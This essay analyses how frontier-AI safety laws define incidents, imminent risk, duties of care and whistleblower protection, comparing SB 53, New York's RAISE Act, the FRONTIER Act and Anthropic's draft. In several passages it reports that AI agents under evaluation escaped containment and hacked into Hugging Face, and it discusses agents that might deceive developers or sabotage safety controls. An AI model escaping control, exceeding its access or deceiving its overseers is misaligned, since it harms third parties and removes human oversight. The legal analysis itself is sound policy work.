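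- The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were under evaluation, but even a test of hacking ability is not designed to make a model deceive its developer, so this exception probably doesn't apply.
- The conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act gives no baseline for the increase. A developer could argue that an escape only reveals what its model could already do, so the risk is better known but no higher. If that argument succeeded, almost no incident could qualify, so a court should probably ask whether the event gives reason to think the risk is higher than people had believed.

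The state's conclusion is therefore sound unless the agents deceived OpenAI to escape or avoid notice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of them triggered California's law.

### Proposals to widen the definition

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. He has a good case on incident reporting, because SB 1047 would have required reports of events that increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was injured. Those events included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested. But SB 1047 also contained much stronger duties, and the hack is weaker evidence for those.

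New York had a similar definition and gave it up. Under the RAISE Act as signed in December 2025, an event counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm" and belonged to a list of types. The list included autonomous behavior that no user had requested, theft of weights and the critical failure of a model's controls. The Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified. The March 2026 amendments brought in California's term, "critical safety incident", and largely California's wording, four months before the hack. (Neither version applied in July, because the act takes effect in January 2027.)

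The original definition was better in that it accepted evidence of danger in place of an injury, but it also had limits. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The test for blaming a developer for that harm was "probable consequence", which the Future of Privacy Forum considers narrower than SB 53's test. A developer could also have disputed what counted as an "increased" risk, as it can under the deception part of California's definition.

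OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defined these as behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's confidential information.

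This wording covers the Hugging Face hack, drops the injury condition, and, by using "could", includes near misses. It is otherwise narrow, as Constantin notes. Because "and" joins its two parts, it might not cover an agent that broke into a hospital and deleted its records without exposing them, although patients could die. It would also not cover an agent that sabotaged OpenAI's own safety controls, since no third party is involved, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger security against models that get around internal controls. The quoted passage requires monitoring but not reporting. Unless an amendment also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect another hack like the Hugging Face one and have no duty to tell the state.

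*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and predicts that incidents such as models gaining unauthorized access to outside databases will become more common. (Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.) If the aim is to generate evidence, the injury conditions work against it, because regulators can learn as much from an escape that hurts nobody as from one that hurts somebody. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which could omit the year's best-known incident if developers report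 only what the law requires.

The FRONTIER Act takes the simplest approach by copying the four parts of California's definition and deleting the words about death and injury from the parts on model weights and loss of control. Anthropic's June framework (Anthropic, 2026) removed the injury condition for stolen weights but kept it for loss of control. The table applies the definitions to two events in which nobody is physically injured.

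| Text | Someone steals a model's weights | Agents escape and break into another company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not reportable | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Probably reportable |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Reportable | Reportable if an escape is a "loss of control" |
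| Anthropic's June framework | Reportable | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer |

Because the FRONTIER Act omits the injury condition, its undefined phrase "loss of control" could cover a test model that ran ten minutes too long as well as a dangerous escape. The bill's provision on model weights is also broad, because unauthorized "access" includes an engineer opening the wrong file. Representative Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, seems to prefer too many reports to too few. Lau and colleagues summarize a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting further and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

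### "Imminent" risk and the power to stop a model

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government try to halt a model that poses an imminent "enumerated risk". SB 53 contains no such power, but the bill uses California's figures to set the scale of harm that counts. The harm must also come from one of a list of sources, which Stanciuc gives as a bioweapon, a cyberattack and a model that escapes its developer's control. That list is narrower than California's, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

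"Imminent" could mean that the harm is about to happen or that the danger already exists. The difference matters most for risks that build up slowly. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each month that somebody will use a model for a mass killing. Over three years the total chance is 1 − 0.999^36, or about 3.5 percent, which most people would call material. Yet there may be no month in which an attack is about to happen, and under the first meaning the risk becomes imminent only when an attacker is ready. If the developer has published the model's weights by then, a court can't recall the copies.

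The US House of Representatives bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This adopts the second meaning and leaves "imminent" with almost no effect, because a 3.5 percent chance of disaster is a present risk from the day the model exists. A court might therefore hesitate to read the definition so broadly.

Workplace safety law offers a third meaning. It treats a danger as imminent if it could kill or seriously injure someone immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Under this test, a slow-moving threat can be imminent if ordinary enforcement would take even longer.

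The procedures differ even more than the definitions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce can issue an order without going to court:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary finds that there is no time.
- The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
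- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only on a new finding.
- Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the order until it is final, and a court can then overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it is arbitrary.

An order can cover development and internal use as well as release, and it normally extends to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the original's output. Violators face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations can lead to prison.

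Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before any halt takes effect. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, called this "an absurdly high bar" in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in his newsletter, thezvi. By Calvin's account, the department must show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court owes the department's judgment no deference. The court must also consider how an order would harm the developer, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Calvin objects to the combination of requirements. A court could require proof that the harm is imminent, or that no alternative would prevent it, without making the power useless, but a government that has to prove both in an emergency may run out of time.

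The two texts would probably give different results if applied to the Hugging Face hack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could have argued that agents able to escape and attack outside systems were a present catastrophic risk, and suspended their use that day. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had to convince a judge that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was imminent, even though the attack had caused neither.

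Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, told critics in a statement reproduced by thezvi that the thresholds come directly from California law, though it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. The figures do come from California law, but not all of the test does. California uses the thresholds to decide which risks a company must assess and disclose, so a high threshold there means the public gets less information, while in the draft it can leave a dangerous model running.

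Cimino also defended some of the draft's improvements, saying that a court could halt a model's internal use and that developers would have to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The Hugging Face hack was not reportable under the June framework, but it would be under the draft if this description is accurate. Mowshowitz's complaint that such an event "would not trigger anything" would then be right about the power to halt a model but wrong about reporting.

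Anthropic's main argument for the court's role is that the government could abuse a power to halt models. The company has reason to worry, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to Lawfare. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, and notes that Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

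But Cimino says the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. An administration that wanted to punish a company could therefore use those powers to repeat the June order without proving to a court that anything was imminent, while officials worried about a dangerous model at home would have to meet the draft's full test. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. It makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could avoid that limit by giving a different reason.

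Anthropic's June framework suggests a compromise among its options for preventing overreach. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, an agency could impose provisional remedies that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. This would let the government act before a judge makes the final decision. Mowshowitz makes a related point about Cimino's comparison with workplace safety, where the government can already get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer.

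Cimino said Anthropic was considering stricter incident reporting, in addition to the promised rewrite of the passage on state laws. He made no specific commitment on the word "imminent", saying only that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Amodei's November 30 outline is not a redrafted bill, and Trahan has not yet released the full text of her bill.

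## What developers must do: "reasonable", "appropriate" and "acceptable"

Emergency powers to halt a model matter only once ordinary precautions have failed. Those precautions come from the duties that a law places on every covered developer. From firmest to softest, these are a ban, a duty to achieve a result, a duty to take a certain level of care, a duty to carry out a process such as testing, and a duty to publish one's own plan and follow it.

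| Kind of duty | Where it appears | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | SB 1047's final text and the original RAISE Act: no release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | "unreasonable" |
| Required result | SB 1047's June 2024 drafts; the EU's code of practice; the FRONTIER Act's top tier | "reasonable assurance", "acceptable", "adequate" |
| Level of care | SB 1047's final text | "reasonable care" |
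| Required process | Article 55 of the AI Act; Illinois's independent audits | "state of the art", or the auditor's methods |
| Published plan | SB 53; the RAISE Act as amended | Whatever words the developer chooses |

The order reflects how much choice a law leaves to the developer, not how much safety it produces. A ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" risk would prevent few releases if judges found most risks reasonable, and a process duty that specified good tests could easily achieve more.

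### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let a developer skip most of its duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a planned model would have a hazardous capability. Under the June 5 draft of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer instead had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model would not even "come close" to such a capability, allowing for later modifications. The draft specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It is therefore not a guarantee, but developers that were 70 percent and 97 percent confident could both claim to have it.

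Later that month a committee proposed removing the exemption and making the phrase part of the main duty. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a developer's safety protocol would have to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm (roughly, mass casualties or $500 million in damage). Several parties would judge whether developers met this standard. From 2028, an accredited auditor would have to certify compliance. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' own certifications and advise the attorney general, who could sue. The bill also called for model jury instructions.

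In August the bill's author, Senator Wiener, changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained why in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*: models can behave unexpectedly, nobody can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

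The two standards differ most when the evidence is poor. Suppose a developer runs every known test of whether its model helps people make pathogens, and the results are inconclusive. The developer can't give reasonable assurance, because that requires good grounds for confidence in the outcome. It may still have taken reasonable care, a standard that concerns its conduct, because it did everything a sensible developer would do. The attorney general could reply that a sensible developer doesn't release a model it can't assess, but would have to persuade a court of that.

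The final text of SB 1047 also kept a ban on releasing a model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Being careful would therefore not be enough to protect the developer of the untested pathogen model. But the state would have to show that the risk was unreasonable, and inconclusive tests are weak evidence of that. Under the June wording, the same tests would have counted against the developer. The ban was also narrower than in the June 5 draft, which barred some developers from even starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained.

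One critic of the new standard, quoted in SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*, asked, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" The amendments had abolished the Frontier Model Division, so the evaluation would fall mainly to a court. The court would consider four factors that the bill called "relevant but not conclusive", including whether the developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models. Auditors would still report on compliance every year, but a developer no longer needed their certificate before release.

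A guide to the bill, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". The definition is circular, but of a kind familiar to lawyers. The guide also says that existing law already makes people liable for foreseeable harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If so, the final bill mainly added ways to enforce that standard. The attorney general could seek an injunction before anyone was hurt. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent risk could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, so the maximum for a newly trained model was above $10 million.

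### New York drops its ban

The RAISE Act began with a similar ban. As passed in June 2025, it barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. These developers also had to put safeguards in place against such risks.

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. This overstates the formal power, because the attorney general would choose which developers to sue, but a judge would decide whether the risk was unreasonable. In practice, though, a company about to release a model might accept the attorney general's opinion rather than test it in court.

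According to Cooley, Governor Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that it be amended, and the March 2026 amendments replaced the ban with California's duty to publish and follow a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the new text also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, so the department could make the duty less vague by specifying what a framework must contain. California's legislature gave no agency a comparable power over frameworks.

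### The developer writes the standard

Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The act does not ban releasing a dangerous model or impose a duty of reasonable care. It also "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). But a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

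The vague terms that matter most are therefore in the company's own document. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until two outside laboratories have confirmed that it gives no more help with pathogens than a textbook does. Another promises to apply "appropriate mitigations" before release. If both release a model after only one laboratory has checked it, the first has broken the law and the second almost certainly hasn't. The second can also announce that it has complied, and that claim would be hard to disprove. The law thus gives cautious companies a reason to delete specific commitments, which are the most useful part of a framework.

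A late amendment weakened the ban on misleading statements by exempting those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so a developer that honestly but carelessly misreports its compliance is still liable. Two other late changes probably matter more. The legislature dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois has since required audits, but checking a developer's compliance with a framework can't add requirements that the framework lacks.

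Supporters of this design think publicity will push developers toward more specific wording. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. Journalists, customers and employees can compare the frameworks, and a developer whose rivals all name their thresholds may be embarrassed to use only vague terms. The act also requires a framework to describe how the developer defines its thresholds, so a court could reject one with no real description. It is still undecided how detailed a framework must be, and the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists this among the choices California has to make early.

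### "Acceptable" risk in Europe and Congress

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art", to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate has no adjective, so read literally, it could mean removing every systemic risk or making each one slightly smaller.

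The EU's code of practice fills the gap. Independent experts wrote it under the Commission's supervision and published it in July 2025, and a provider that signs it can rely on it to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter uses four main qualifiers:

- "Acceptable" sets the target. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable.
- "Appropriate" describes the mitigations. The code's glossary explains it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the method is established practice or something newer.
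- "State of the art" describes the evaluations and means the forefront of the field, beyond ordinary best practice. The standard therefore rises as testing improves, but the best available test may still be a poor one.
- "Proportionate" adjusts the effort to the risk, which justifies more work on a dangerous model and less paperwork for a safer one.

Each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable". For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and add a safety margin for errors in its assessment. This is firmer than SB 53 because the signatory must state a criterion, justify it to the Commission's AI Office and hold back a model that fails it. However, a signatory that sets a generous tier will find more risks acceptable than a cautious one would, and it is not yet clear whether the AI Office will object.

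The third draft of the code, from March 2025, set a minimum level of security for unreleased models by referring to a published scale from the think tank RAND. In the final code, each signatory defines its own security goal, although the goal must cover threats from outside criminals and insiders. The draft also called for reducing systemic risks to acceptable levels and then further where appropriate, while the final commitment requires only acceptable levels. This removes one reason for a provider to halve a risk that is already acceptable, even when doing so would be cheap.

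Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier, not the developer, would decide whether a very large developer's framework, if followed as written, is adequate to hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the newsletter Amuse on X. Developers classed only as "large" would face yearly audits of whether they follow their frameworks, but not of whether the frameworks are adequate. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, praises the bill for setting one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and for letting the government revoke the license of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

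Amuse on X worries that too few firms will qualify as verifiers, so that developers wait months for a verdict and never learn why they failed. It also concedes that developers might shop around for a lenient verifier. It proposes that verifiers give written reasons when they reject a developer. If verifiers also had to explain approvals, their reasons could gradually give "adequate" a shared meaning.

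### How courts make vague duties precise

Lawyers have a good reply to anyone who thinks that words like these are empty: courts have worked with them for a long time and made many of them fairly exact. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the owner was negligent depended on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happened (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

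B < P × L

When a precaution only reduces the probability of an accident, P stands for the reduction. Suppose a filter costs a developer $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. It prevents an expected loss of 0.004 × $1 billion, or $4 million, so a reasonable developer would install it. A second filter also costs $2 million but cuts the chance only from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. It prevents an expected loss of $500,000, so the developer can leave it out. This comparison gives "reasonable care" a definite meaning, at least where people can estimate the numbers.

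Hand's formula also shows a weakness in the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable mitigation, which compares a model's anticipated benefits with its level of catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion in anticipated benefits and an expected loss of $10 billion would pass, even if its developer had refused to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. Under Hand's formula, that refusal would be negligent, because the formula compares the cost of each precaution with the resulting reduction in risk.

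British safety law can require more precaution than Hand's test. Its central phrase, "reasonably practicable", was interpreted in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that the mine's owner must weigh the risk, before any accident, against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can omit a precaution only if it proves that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. A British court might therefore require the second filter even though it costs four times what it saves and Hand's test would not require it.

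Parliament built the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 around the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is generally intolerable for workers, and that the limit for the public should be 1 in 10,000. Between those limits and about 1 in a million, an employer must keep reducing the risk until further steps would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. The European Commission sued Britain on the ground that the qualifier weakened employers' duties too much, and lost in 2007. The phrase acquired a more precise meaning through use, as defenders of such standards say a good one does, but this took decades of accidents, prosecutions and guidance.

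### Rare, catastrophic and secret risks

Frontier AI may not repeat this history. Accidents in mines and factories killed people often enough for courts to hear many cases and for engineers to estimate probabilities. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Under Hand's formula, a $5 million safeguard that would prevent a $10 billion disaster is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 2,000. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is either $100 million or $100,000, and a company can justify buying the safeguard or going without it by choosing between the two estimates.

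Very large harms create a further problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a safeguard costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it saves society an expected $10 million. But a developer with only $1 billion in assets would save itself an expected $1 million at most, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to buy the safeguard. A court judgment after a disaster of that size would also come too late to be of much use.

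Secrecy and limits on who can sue make precedents even scarcer. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from the state's public records law, and developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. New York's act likewise gives private citizens no right to sue, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Settlements could leave no ruling. A court deciding what a reasonable developer does might have little evidence beyond a few developers' accounts of their own practices.

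Hand gave part of the answer in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboat owners argued that their tugs had no working radios to warn of a storm because most tugs didn't carry them. He held that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires, so common practice is not a complete defense. Defenders of flexible duties can also point to nuclear power in Britain, where "reasonably practicable" has a detailed meaning even though serious reactor accidents are very rare. The operator has to justify its design to an inspector in advance, and the inspector can demand changes without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit.

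This is a strong reply for laws that give a regulator similar access. New York's department could use its rulemaking power to do some of this work, and so could the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. The reply is weaker for SB 53, because no official has to approve a framework before the developer relies on it. The comparison with reactors also has limits, since engineers know how often pumps and valves fail and can combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant, while AI developers have no comparable rates for the parts of a model. Inspectors could probably establish fairly soon what counts as a competent test of whether a model can help with pathogens, but they would find it much harder to say what chance of a pandemic is acceptable.

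### A voluntary promise with a new condition

The same thing can happen to a voluntary promise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for the dangers. Even then, the promise depended heavily on what counted as an adequate safeguard. By October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

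The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made the main promise depend on competition. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Suppose that in March Anthropic has a dangerous model, its safeguards are not ready and it has a one-year lead. The policy calls for delay. If a rival catches up in May, the commitment lapses, although the model is just as dangerous. Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is "significant".

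Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that some safeguards in the old policy, such as security against the best-resourced governments, were more than one company could achieve alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports. If a lone pause would not reduce the total danger, a promise to make one has little value. But every developer can reason this way about the others, including those with the weakest protections, and then nobody pauses.

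A company could make the same change to a promise in its SB 53 framework. It would have to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification, but it would not need anyone's permission.

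## Why qualifiers accumulate and who gives them meaning

SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers. Legislators added most of the limits on that protection shortly before the final votes in September 2025. The table compares the enacted law with the version that reached a July hearing, as summarized by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

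| | July text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees and contractors, including outside firms that assess catastrophic risk | Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| What they can report | Activities that "pose a catastrophic risk" | "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk" |
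| Casualties needed | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "a single incident" |
| Cyberattacks that count | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only those with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

A California Legislature analysis of the September 2 version still described protection for contractors, but the September 5 version left them out. The only change in the table that widened the law was the reduction of the casualty figure from 100 to 50. This change appears in the committee's July amendments, although the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization that investigated the amendments, dates it to September.

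Suppose a developer follows its published framework exactly, and a safety team member, an engineer who works on billing, and a contractor who tests the model for weaknesses all conclude that its new model could help someone start an epidemic. If they tell the attorney general, SB 53 protects the safety team member, probably doesn't protect the engineer, and doesn't protect the contractor. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the engineer would also be protected if the company had broken its framework, because California protects any employee who reports a violation of law.

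LawAI finds it unclear who is "responsible" for the risk of critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights can be such an incident, so the phrase might cover everyone who works on information security or only the safety team. Even if security engineers are covered, they are protected for warning that the weights are badly guarded only if the danger is catastrophic or the company is breaking the law.

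A covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic danger exists, and doesn't have to prove that the catastrophe will happen. The San Francisco Public Press overstates this requirement when it describes the law as protecting employees only after harm has occurred, or if they predict a catastrophe. But LawAI expects the high threshold to discourage people from coming forward, since few employees could say whether a danger threatens 49 lives or 51.

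### Who asked for the changes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Senator Wiener's office about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. Wiener's staff acknowledged talking with TechNet, an industry group, and receiving "technical assistance" from Anthropic, though this doesn't establish who requested the whistleblower changes. Adam Billen, also of Encode, testified that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people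 involved.

Gandhi defended the result by arguing that if too many people qualified, more of them would use the protection unfairly against companies. He said the sponsors took companies' trade secrets seriously as well as public safety. But the July text already protected only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company, so a contractor who went to a newspaper would have had no protection. Concern for trade secrets is therefore a better reason to limit where a report can go than to limit who can make one.

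The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had backed earlier drafts, criticized the narrower protections. Billen told the committee that the final amendments brought the bill closer to the recommendations of the governor's expert working group. On whistleblowers, the amendments moved the bill further from those recommendations, because the group had recommended covering contractors and third parties, according to the Public Press.

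### Five explanations

Legislators who disagree may add qualifiers until enough of them can vote for the text. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members who draft statutes, and most said that the need for consensus produced unclear wording. Most also blamed lack of time and the complexity of the subject, which can produce unclear wording even when everyone agrees. Compromise among legislators does not explain the qualifiers in SB 53 well. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for an early version, which was mostly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and 29 to 8 for the narrowed bill. Wiener had enough votes, but he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill.

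Lobbying by the regulated companies explains more. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California lawmakers, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that tech lobbyists ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may", sometimes at the last minute. Gandhi says that companies objected to the whistleblower provisions in particular, and that the final text gave them much of what they wanted. But the governor's staff might have had the same worries unprompted. The industry also lost on several points. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the September text unless it was amended, and they failed to get a 60-day period to correct violations.

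Drafters may also fear that a law will cover harmless cases or fail in court. Gandhi's defense is partly based on such concerns, but a lobbyist would raise them too, so it is hard to tell sincere fear from pressure. The fear is more likely to be sincere if the drafter chose the narrowest exclusion that would solve the problem. In July, the requirement of reasonable cause already excluded baseless reports, so excluding all contractors seems to go further than a fear of overbreadth alone would justify.

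The qualifiers added to narrow the law also gave its opponents a new reason to call it vague. In a letter that the committee reproduces, the three trade groups objected to the "inherently subjective nature" of the words "specific and substantial danger". CalChamber later made a similar complaint about narrowing words in the bill on automated firing decisions.

Some wording is loose because it tries to cover technology that doesn't exist yet. SB 53 describes an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which excludes almost nothing but should still fit in ten years. Similarly, its whistleblower provisions cover a frontier developer's smaller models as well as those above the compute threshold. Future-proofing doesn't explain the September amendments well, though. They removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, which a legislature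 that mainly wanted to keep up with technology would have kept.

Drafters copied some of the wording that nobody seems to have chosen for its effect. SB 53 requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Both phrases match the European Parliament's draft of June 2023. Harmonization, which saves companies from learning a new vocabulary, hardly explains this match, because the European draft never became law. It could explain why New York's March 2026 amendments brought in most of California's wording. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and an industry-funded political group had lobbied Governor Hochul to align New York's original act with SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025, but the bill's sponsors resisted and kept its stronger accountability provisions.

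Copied words can also have a different effect in a new law. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", which LawAI reads as including significant harm to one person. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase, but employees who aren't reporting a violation of law must also show that the danger results from a catastrophic risk.

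### Who fills in the terms

California gave its agencies little power to settle what these words mean. The Office of Emergency Services can designate federal rules as equivalent to parts of SB 53, and the Department of Technology can recommend new scope definitions. LawAI points out that the attorney general will receive reports of catastrophic risk but has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law.

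A court may eventually decide who counts as a covered employee, but only if someone loses a job and sues. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that the law's "caveats and qualifications" will make such cases expensive and slow. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum for a large frontier developer. An employee who wins a lawsuit can also get damages.

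Standards bodies and auditors could supply some of the missing detail. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Companies help to shape those best practices through their own conduct. Auditors have no required role in California because the September amendments removed it.

Companies usually interpret the vague terms first. A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, so its lawyers have to decide who is covered long before a judge does. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, as saying of developers that "they will be defining their own safety protocols". Companies also hold the facts needed to apply the clear terms,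 and outside counts have differed. The Public Press counted five companies under SB 53 in September 2025. Four months later, LawAI found only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI also met the revenue test.

### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that when organizations are the first to interpret an ambiguous law, they create visible structures, such as a written policy or a compliance office, to signal that they are obeying it. Managers prefer structures that interfere little with the business. Edelman thought organizations were most likely to respond this way when a law had ambiguous wording, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced.

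Edelman's example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in employment without defining it. She surveyed 346 organizations across the United States and traced when each one set up an office for equal employment opportunity or adopted formal rules against discrimination. She used event-history analysis, which estimates how likely an organization is to adopt a measure in a given year if it hasn't already. These offices and rules spread after the act, and organizations with closer ties to government tended to adopt them sooner. The study doesn't establish whether they reduced discrimination.

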